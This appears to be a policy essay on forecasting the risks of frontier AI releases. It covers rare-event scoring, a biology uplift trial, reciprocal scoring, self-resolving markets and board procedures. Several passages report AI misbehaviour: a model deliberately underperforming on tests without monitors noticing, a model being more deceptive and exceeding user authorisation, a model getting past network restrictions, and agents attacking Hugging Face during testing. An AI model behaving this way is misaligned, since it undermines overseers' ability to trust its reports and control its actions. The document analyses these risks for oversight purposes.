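Here *γ* is how much more the adviser earns from honesty than from the best lie when the grading is independent, and *D* is the adviser's stake in the decision. *L* is how strongly the payment depends on the verdict, and *ε* is how much the adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the verdicts.

If honesty is worth $5,000, the stake is $2,000 and *L* is $10,000, an influence of 10 percentage points is tolerable, because $2,000 + 2 × $10,000 × 0.10 = $4,000. At 20 points the total is $6,000, which exceeds $5,000, so the guarantee no longer holds. Paying more for accuracy can outweigh a stake in the decision, but it can't offset the forecaster's influence on the grader, because *γ* and *L* grow together. The developer should therefore withhold the forecasts from the investigators until they have reached their verdict.

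## Testing forecasts when only one option is observed

Even the forecast for the option taken is hard to test if the harm is rare. In the 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert put the chance of a major epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched expert virologists. Suppose the true risk is 1.5% every year. There will be no epidemic in 98.5% of years, and in those years a forecaster who said 0.3% will get a better Brier score than one who said 1.5%.

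The evidence will eventually favour the right forecast, but very slowly. A year with an epidemic is five times as likely under a 1.5% risk as under a 0.3% risk. A quiet year is slightly more likely under the 0.3% risk, by a factor of 0.997 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 1.012. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence from separate years adds up, and an average year contributes

0.015 × ln(0.015 ÷ 0.003) + 0.985 × ln(0.985 ÷ 0.997) = 0.02414 − 0.01193 = 0.01221

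in favour of 1.5%. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of 2.996, so the expected evidence reaches that level after

2.996 ÷ 0.01221 ≈ 245 years.

About 3.7 epidemics would happen in that time, which would multiply the odds by 370. The 241 quiet years would divide them by 18.6, leaving odds of about 20 to 1. With no epidemics at all, the evidence would still take almost 250 years to favour 0.3% by the same margin.

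The cyberattack in the running example is more common, but its forecasts are closer together. If the true annual risk under full release is 5.0%, it would take about 520 years of observations for the evidence to favour 5.0% over 3.0% by 20 to 1. Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, but a developer may replace its model within months.

A board can collect evidence faster by asking its panel hundreds of unrelated questions about rare events. If events that the panel calls 1.5% likely happen about 1.5% of the time, the panel is well calibrated. But good calibration on those questions doesn't show that the panel's forecast for this model is right, or what would have happened under the options the board rejected.

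### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers can observe two options at once by assigning people to them at random. Each person experiences only one option, but the groups are alike on average, so the difference between their results estimates the effect of choosing one option over the other.

Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI's abilities in biology, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them a protocol. The staff who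 judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. The table shows the median forecasts. It omits the 30 biosecurity experts, whose median fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

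| | Success without language models | Success with language models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' forecasts were closest to the two success rates, and the virologists' were furthest away. However, the virologists' medians imply the smallest proportional effect, which was closest to the observed ratio. The comparison is rough because it uses medians instead of each person's pair of forecasts, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. It still shows that the people who best predict how often something happens may not be the best at predicting how much an intervention changes it.

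The trial was a better test of the forecast success rates than of the forecast effect of language models. If the true success rate with language models were 27%, about 21 of the 77 people in that group should have finished, so that forecast was clearly too high. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. All three ratios implied by the forecasts fall within that range.

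Few people finished because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without them, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, except one. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, although their range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker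 evidence than the planned comparison.

The result surprised most of the forecasters but changed their views of the final outcome only slightly. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

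This is reasonable, because skill at laboratory tasks is only an intermediate outcome. Causing an epidemic also requires obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and carrying out the whole process, all of which the trial left out. If a repeat found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without, however, the forecasters' median forecast for an outbreak would rise to 0.7%.

One noisy trial of models from mid-2025 isn't enough to determine how much today's models help. The participants used systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become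 better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

The forecasters expected only slow change. After learning the result, they predicted a median success rate of 7% with language models in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A developer could test such a forecast by commissioning a repeat with its own new model.

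### Staged rollouts as experiments

A developer can learn about some effects of release by choosing at random who gets access first. Suppose it has vetted 200 organisations and draws lots to give 100 of them access in February and the rest in May. By the end of April, the early group has repaired an average of 12 serious flaws per organisation, and the waiting group has repaired eight. If the groups don't affect each other, access led to four extra repairs per organisation.

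The draw has to be random. Otherwise the developer would probably start with its most careful customers, who might have repaired more flaws anyway. The developer also has to decide in advance what it will count and when, so that it can't later pick the month in which the model looks best.

Spillover between groups can make the comparison understate or exaggerate the benefit of access. If the early group repairs an open-source program that everyone uses, the waiting group benefits too. Suppose access raises the early group's average from eight repairs to twelve, and spillover raises the waiting group's from eight to ten. The comparison would show two extra repairs, when access actually added four. The comparison would exaggerate the benefit if criminals responded to the early group's better defences by attacking the waiting group instead. If each group would normally suffer 50 attacks and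 criminals moved ten, the early group would have 40 and the waiting group 60. The comparison would show 20 fewer attacks in the early group, although the total would still be 100.

Harm from a full release would spill over even more. If a developer opened its model to everyone in a random half of countries, criminals there could attack hospitals anywhere, so attacks might double in both halves and the comparison would show no effect. The Active Site researchers had much more control over access, since participants worked in a supervised laboratory on computers that blocked language models. Even so, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group said they had occasionally used AI tools to help with the study. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions, but a developer can't supervise its customers so closely.

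One way to measure spillover is to randomise whole industries as well as individual organisations. In some industries no organisation gets early access, and in others half of them do. The difference in average outcomes between organisations without access in the two kinds of industry is an estimate of the spillover. The disadvantage is that the experiment is effectively smaller, because 200 organisations might belong to only 20 industries.

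Harm can also occur too late for the experiment to detect. If criminals need nine months to prepare an attack, none will have happened when the waiting group gets access in May. By November, both groups will have had the model for months, and comparing them will no longer show the effect of access. Extending the wait to a year would help, but the waiting group would go without the benefits for longer.

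Even immediate harm may be too rare for a staged rollout to measure. Suppose 2% of organisations normally suffer a serious breach each year and access doubles that rate. Over three months, we would expect 0.5 breaches among 100 organisations without access and one among 100 with it. A staged rollout is therefore better at measuring common results, such as repairs, account bans or minor breaches, than at estimating the added risk of a $1 billion attack. It can still improve the estimate of that risk if forecasters say beforehand how the common results would change their estimate.

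### Grading forecasters against each other's answers

When no outcome or experiment is available, a board can grade forecasts against other forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best way to predict that team's answer is to look for the truth too.

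The method can fail if forecasters expect less effort from each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win the prize.

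Forecasters may also ignore important information, such as an obscure article, if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Larger teams don't help with a developer's confidential test results, which outsiders can't find.

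Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who made forecasts about four weeks ahead on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly told some participants that prizes would depend on a Brier score, which compares forecasts with outcomes, and told others that prizes would depend on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. The rest got no reward for accuracy. Both rewarded groups did better than the third group. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring by outcomes for people's central estimates, but slightly worse for the whole range of possible values they gave.

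This is good evidence that people will work to predict a respected panel's forecasts. It is weaker evidence about rejected options, because the researchers told the superforecasters on that panel that actual outcomes would determine their scores. A panel forecasting what would have happened under a rejected option can't be scored that way, since there is no outcome to observe.

The second test was closer to a real policy decision. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then predicted that number again under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. To avoid confounding, Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose that each policy took effect immediately.

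The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). Both expected the most benefit from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, with an overall median forecast of more than 40,000 lives saved. Some of the rankings fit later research. For example, the forecasters expected little benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of European regions found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

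Although the teams agreed with each other, their forecasts of deaths were much too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Their estimates of lives saved could still be right, because those are differences between forecasts, but the teams' agreement doesn't show that they are.

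Reciprocal scoring can even penalise someone who avoids a shared error. Suppose the true risk under full release is 5%, but everyone on both teams believes it is 1%. They all get perfect scores. A dissenter who works out the correct figure and reports it receives a penalty of

(0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016.

If the board graded the forecasts by outcomes, the people who said 1% would have an expected Brier penalty higher by the same 0.0016 on the 0-to-1 scale. Reciprocal scoring gives the dissenter a reason to report 1% too. In the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

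### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market uses the last forecaster's answer in place of the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a design in which people give their probabilities one at a time and can see every earlier answer. After each answer, the market has a fixed chance of ending. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else earns money according to how much their answer improved on the one before it, measured against the final forecast.

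Suppose the forecast of an attack stands at 2%, somebody raises it to 4%, and the market ends at 5%. That person's score is

0.05 ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) + 0.95 ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.015.

At $10,000 per unit, the person earns about $150. If later forecasters reject the change and the market ends at 2%, the same answer scores about −0.006, a loss of about $63. Someone who repeats the previous answer earns nothing, so forecasters can't make money by all giving the same number.

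The last forecaster has seen everyone else's answers, so they should know more than any of the others. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough informed people take part, reason correctly and start from the same beliefs. An early forecaster could try to mislead the later ones, but in a large enough group the later forecasters have enough information of their own to correct the error.

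Their proof also assumes that each forecaster has separate information, meaning that it is independent of the others' information once the true answer is fixed. Forecasters who have all read the same safety report don't meet that condition. If the report is good reason to double the odds of an attack, a forecast of 1% should rise to about 2%. But if three people each raise the forecast after reading the report, and the final forecaster treats their changes as three separate pieces of evidence, the odds go up eightfold and the forecast reaches 7.5%. The market would pay the people who moved the forecast towards that mistake.

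Della Penna shows that if a crowd is graded on its own shared record, the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as more people hold the same information. Grading each person against a verdict based only on everyone else's reports can avoid this, but it can't correct a false belief that everyone holds.

Srinivasan and colleagues call the practical evidence on these methods limited and mixed. A board can use them to encourage careful work on the rejected options, but it shouldn't treat close agreement as proof of accuracy. It should at least combine them with questions whose outcomes will be known. Forecasters who don't know which option the board will take also don't know which of their answers it will later check against events.

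### Simulations that can be rerun

In a simulation, researchers can go back to the moment of choice and take the other option. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, used this approach in a programme called FOCUS, which aimed to improve answers to questions such as how history would have changed if someone had acted differently on a particular date. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted that there had been little research on the accuracy of such answers, although organisations rely on them whenever they draw lessons from a failure. Because history can't be rerun, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations.

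Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, report one result from the programme. Teams of three studied what had happened in one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and a model of city traffic. They then forecast what would have happened under three different scenarios. Each team spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions. Its members built causal models, gave a first forecast, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers.

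The researchers then looked for the best way to combine the three people's answers. Including each person's first forecast as well as their final one improved accuracy the most. Giving more weight to people with higher "factual outcome accuracy" made the combined forecast slightly less accurate than a simple average. This is weak evidence that people who are good at judging what happens aren't especially good at judging what would have happened otherwise, because the difference was tiny and the measure may only reflect how well people read the record of the original game.

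*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the same idea to test AI forecasters in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete for land, money and technology. Forecasters read a report on the world at turn 60 and predict what it will look like up to 210 turns later. The researchers can also copy the saved game, make one change and run it again. In pilot tests, they gave a civilisation 500 extra gold or changed its government to a republic. They can then see what happens with and without the change, and score the forecasts for both.

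Simulations could also solve the rare-event problem. Lee and colleagues suggest running a simulation many times from the same starting position, with different random numbers each time, and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. An event with a 1.5% chance would happen about 15 times in 1,000 runs, so testing the forecast wouldn't require centuries of observation.

Skill in the game may not carry over to the real world. Across 30 language models, accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions about Freeciv had only a 0.43 correlation with accuracy on a test using real data. Lee and colleagues call their tests of interventions a demonstration, too small to be a full benchmark. The computer players in Freeciv also follow fixed rules, while real attackers would adapt to a release. A developer could build a simulation of cyberattacks and defences, but forecasters would then learn to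 predict its designers' assumptions.

### What a good forecasting record shows

A board can't observe what would have happened under the options it rejected, so it may have to judge its forecasters by their record on other questions. AI forecasters cost less than superforecasters, can answer thousands of questions, and have improved quickly.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared language models with people on Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but remained well behind expert forecasters. In June 2026, Abaluck reanalysed results from ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting on real events, and found that the best models were about as accurate as the median public participant but less accurate than superforecasters.

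Abaluck's comparison with humans is indirect because the people answered one set of questions in July 2024, while the newer models answered different ones in 2025 and 2026. To connect the two periods, he used two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which both took part in six rounds in 2025. He also chose the best model in each round from its earlier results, to avoid giving the AI systems credit for luck. The evidence that models have improved is fairly strong, but an error in the link between the periods would change their position relative to people.

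Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also put superforecasters ahead under a scoring scale introduced in March 2026. The company has an interest in that result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It also noted that only a fraction of the questions had outcomes, and that most of those were short-term. The gap may be closing or already gone on some questions. At a conference in June, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that AI might soon come very close to the best human forecasters or overtake them (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* cites work from 2026 in which AI forecast geopolitical events better than humans did.

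None of these comparisons shows that a forecaster can predict the difference between two options. Suppose the true risks are 5.0% with full release and 3.0% with no release, and two forecasters give these answers:

| | Full release | No release | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 points |
| Forecaster B | 8.0% | 6.0% | 2.0 points |

Forecaster A has the better expected Brier score whichever option the board takes, because A's forecast is closer to the true probability in both columns. But A thinks release adds no risk, while B estimates the added risk exactly. A board that kept only the forecaster with the better record would lose B, whose estimate of the added risk it needed to choose between the options.

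A better test is to have forecasters predict the results of randomised experiments, which measure the effect itself. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* tested language models this way, using the plans of studies that were almost all randomised trials. The models couldn't search the web, and the results came out after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

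Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit that puts effects on different outcomes on a common scale. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. It also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. Related work has used language models to predict the results of survey experiments in psychology and political science.

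These results are the best evidence so far that AI can forecast effects, not just events. But an economics trial is very different from a decision to release a frontier model. Most such trials measure common outcomes, such as earnings or school attendance, and often test policies similar to ones already studied. The study compared the models with simple rules, so it doesn't show whether they beat human experts. Large errors on a few papers also strongly influenced the averages.

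The typical error would be too large for the cyberattack example. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 3% probability, one standard deviation is

√(0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17 percentage points,

so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 0.9 points. The added risk of full release is only 2.0 points. For an epidemic with a 0.3% probability, the same error would be 0.3 points, as large as the whole risk. Errors might be smaller in practice for rare outcomes, but nobody has tested AI forecasters on enough of them to know.

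Abaluck proposes testing AI forecasters on more frequent events related to catastrophic risk before regulators rely on them. The forecasters could predict, for example, release dates, the scores of unreleased models and minor biosecurity failures, and regulators could compare their accuracy with that of superforecasters and prediction markets. The comparison would show whether access to a company's private information improves the forecasts, but most of these questions are about events rather than the effects of a choice.

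A developer can also ask forecasters to predict the effects it will measure in its own experiments. Before it randomly chooses which customers get early access, it can ask every human and AI forecaster how many more flaws the early group will repair than the waiting group. It can grade their answers at the end of April, then do the same for the next model. After several releases, it would know which forecasters had best predicted how early access affects its own customers.

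## Using the forecasts to decide on a release

In 2026, developers mostly made release decisions by testing a model against a capability threshold and then judging whether its safeguards were good enough.

### How developers decided in 2026

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the best documented. On 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and the next day it published the first public warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. On 1 September it judged that these "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Two days later it opened the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6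 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI's evidence was test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's launch-day safety overview reported that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing.

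Neither document estimates the benefit or the probability of serious harm for any of the options. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence. But readers can't tell how it weighed the high refusal rate against the weaker monitoring, or how much more dangerous it thought Astra would be without the limits on its cyber functions.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company can use a bar like this to decide not to release a model as planned,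 but not to determine whether restricting access would have been enough.

Companies also chose different restrictions. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a few selected companies, while OpenAI gave thousands of developers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work (Neowin, *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*). The models differed, so both choices may have been right. Forecasts for each option would show whether the companies disagreed about the risk, the benefit or how to weigh them.

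Anthropic's largest decision of the year concerned training as well as release. On 30 November it announced that it had moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), small-scale research continued during the delay, and the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to dozens already moved. Scripps News reported that Anthropic called the delay proactive and not a response to a particular danger.

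In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay explaining the delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers do and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. That is a good reason to forecast each option separately, with its safeguards described. He also believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A probability for each option would at least make their disagreement more specific.

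### Capability thresholds and forecast triggers

OpenAI's thresholds are a kind of if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have certain protections in place, and will delay release or development until those protections are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

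In his main example, the "if" condition is a model that can advise attackers well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy or even keep the model.

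The ideal test would give the model and basic equipment to people without expertise, and see whether they made a weapon more often than a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous yet, but one that passes may have been trained on similar questions. OpenAI had this worry about Astra, which scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by applying the protections when a model seems close to the threshold.

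If-then commitments have the great advantage of specifying the response in advance. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can also agree on them, because sceptics expect the commitments to require little more than testing. Amodei now wants a legal version, in which authorities could stop a model's training or deployment if its protections fall short of the standard for its capabilities.

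A voluntary commitment is easier to change. In 2024, OpenAI's framework allowed further development of a model only if it was rated "high" or below with safeguards in place. In 2026, OpenAI released a model with a "Critical" capability after strengthening the safeguards. The two ratings aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 rating describes the model's capability before safeguards. But OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

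Abaluck makes a different objection, that a capability may be a poor guide to danger or that tests may reveal it too late. The attack on Hugging Face supports him, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test of their cyber abilities. He proposes that several AI evaluators, built on different models and with read-only access to each laboratory's work, forecast the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months. A high forecast would trigger a pause in frontier development. People would then audit the laboratory, and work would resume once the forecast chance of disaster, assuming work resumed, had fallen for a fixed period.

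The evaluators would run on isolated computers and output only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. Laboratories wouldn't know which models were evaluating them, which would make it harder for their own systems to collude with the evaluators. Superforecasters would supplement the AI forecasts until the evaluators matched their accuracy.

Abaluck says that a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but otherwise leaves the trigger level for later work. He wants regulators to decide beforehand how to combine several risks, and suggests that they might use the largest one. But if five independent disasters each have a 2% chance, the largest risk is 2%, while the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%. When the disasters are similarly bad, the chance of at least one is a better measure.

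A more serious limitation, as Abaluck concedes, is that the forecasts "do not reveal the right action", which might be a pause, customer vetting or better security. A trigger based on total risk would have the same weakness as a ceiling on total risk. Once rivals' models push the baseline above the trigger, the pause can't end, even if this release would add very little risk. Abaluck partly avoids this by counting only disasters in which the developer's own model played a substantial part.

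The condition for ending a pause can also be confounded. An evaluator that assumes work has resumed may infer that the audit went well, and therefore give a lower forecast than the evidence justifies. The regulator should ask what would happen if work resumed today, with the audit as it stands.

Forecasts can also be late, as the predictions about AI matching expert virologists were. A developer should therefore use both forecasts and capability thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold, the developer would have to apply the protections it had already promised and get new forecasts for every option before going further.

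### A procedure for the board

For the board in the running example, which votes on 1 February 2027, the timetable could be as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The board settles the options, the decision rule and the conditions for changing course |
| 11 January | The forecasters receive the same papers as the directors |
| 22 January | The forecasters submit separate answers, then discuss them and revise |
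| 29 January | The forecasters update their answers after the last test results |
| 1 February | The board votes and records its reasons |
| Late April | The forecasters answer again before any wider release |

The board should write down its decision rule before it sees any forecasts. Otherwise directors who want a release can choose whichever rule favours it. With the figures from the worked trade-off, the rule might be: "Exclude any option whose mean added risk is above one point. Of the rest, choose the one with the highest net value, counting the loss from an attack as $500 billion." This rule selects restricted access. If the board later has a good reason to depart from the rule, it should give that reason in writing before it announces the decision.

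The rule should also cover what happens if a rival releases a similar model first. If the board plans to relax its safeguards in that case, it should say how far and ask for a forecast. Otherwise each company could use the other's release to justify its own.

The forecasters shouldn't report to the team that wants to release the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. That advice covers one proposed deployment, but the leadership may need to compare several. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, though OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, a company controls the jobs of its internal assessors, so the board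 should also commission forecasters whose pay and future work don't depend on a release. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have almost the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access could confirm that the panel has received all the relevant results.

For every option, including those it rejects, the board should keep each person's forecast, the date, the papers they had seen and their reasons. If it restricts access in February and considers full release in May, it can compare the February forecasts for full release with new ones to see what has changed. Some of the reasons will be too sensitive to publish, but the board could release an edited version, much as Anthropic did with the redacted risk report linked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

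The board should also state what would make it reverse its choice. Anthropic's chief executive said that he might extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also believes that AI can be built safely, and said that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Both statements commit him to reconsidering, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would make him extend the delay or stop.

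A board that has estimated benefits and losses can work out the figures. In the worked trade-off, full release brings $3 billion more in benefits than restricted access. With a $500 billion loss, it becomes the better choice once the gap between their added risks falls below

$3 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.6 points.

The gap is now 1.6 points. Restricted access becomes worse than no release if the risk it adds rises from the current 0.4 points to more than 1.4 points ($7 billion ÷ $500 billion). If forecasters have said how much a smaller attack or a theft of the weights would change their answers, the board can see in advance which events would move the forecasts past these thresholds.

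The developer also has to be able to reverse the choice quickly. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September. The company has since built a system that can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Withdrawing a public model would be harder, because customers may rely on it.

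### Forecasting again at each stage

The choices begin before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by its own staff and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Amodei proposes that the law require risk assessments when a developer starts training a new frontier model and when its staff start using it. Each of these points is a chance to ask for new forecasts.

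The board learns from a release stage only if it lasts long enough for problems to appear. Astra was at first restricted to use inside the company, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but OpenAI planned only days between giving the first outside organisations access and opening it to the general public. Suppose a serious flaw takes two weeks to surface on average and, until it does, is equally likely to surface on any day. The chance of discovering it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/14), which is 19% after three days, 63% after 14 and 99% after 60.

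Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make the next one more capable, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of about 60 to 90 days after a large advance. These waits are meant to slow AI-driven research, but a release stage also needs to last long enough for problems to appear. The forecasters should therefore estimate how long each important problem would probably take to appear, and the board should set the length of the stage accordingly.

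### Turning forecasts into advice

Directors won't read 28 forecasts from every member of a panel, so someone has to turn them into a short recommendation. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting tested this step with a competition it launched in February 2026. The Centre's forecasters supplied probabilities and reasons on five topics, including autonomous AI agents, a possible AI market crash and biological threats. Entrants chose a topic and wrote a few pages of advice for a political leader, which set out up to three options with their risks and costs and recommended one. People with experience in fields such as national security and AI policy graded the 29 entries.

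The entrants devised their options after receiving the forecasts, so they had to judge for themselves how much each option would change the outcome. That judgment is the hardest step, and a developer can avoid making it unaided by settling the options before requesting forecasts. The competition shows that people can turn forecasts into short, specific advice. It is much weaker evidence that forecasts improve decisions, because no comparison group wrote advice without forecasts and the judges graded the written advice, not the results of following it.

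The organisers had in mind an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. A brief for the developer's board could be this short:

We recommend restricted access. It adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of an attack, compared with 2.0 for full release, and keeps $7 billion of the $10 billion in benefits. Full release would be better only if an attack cost less than $187.5 billion, and we have assumed $500 billion. On that assumption, we would switch to full release if the gap in added risk fell below 0.6 points, and withdraw the model if restricted access added more than 1.4 points.

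An appendix should give the range of individual forecasts and the strongest argument against the recommendation.

### How the process can fail

The people who draw up the options can decide the result before anyone makes a forecast. Suppose the release team had left restricted access out of the worked trade-off. For a loss of $500 billion, the best remaining option would be the three-month delay, which is worth $1.5 billion, compared with $5 billion for restricted access. A board should be suspicious if every alternative to the favoured option is extreme or obviously impractical. It can ask someone who opposes the release to add an option and let the forecasters propose another.

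Withholding information can be just as effective. A panel that saw Astra's refusal rate and its clean record in the simulated hacking tasks, but not the finding that it could evade monitoring, would probably have been too optimistic. Even published results may need context. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. If a forecast jumps when the panel receives a new document about an old test, the developer may have withheld information. The developer should give the panel a list of every test it has run, including unfinished ones, and a named executive should confirm that the list is complete. Abaluck would go further and punish serious concealment with fines, the loss of permission to train models and criminal charges.

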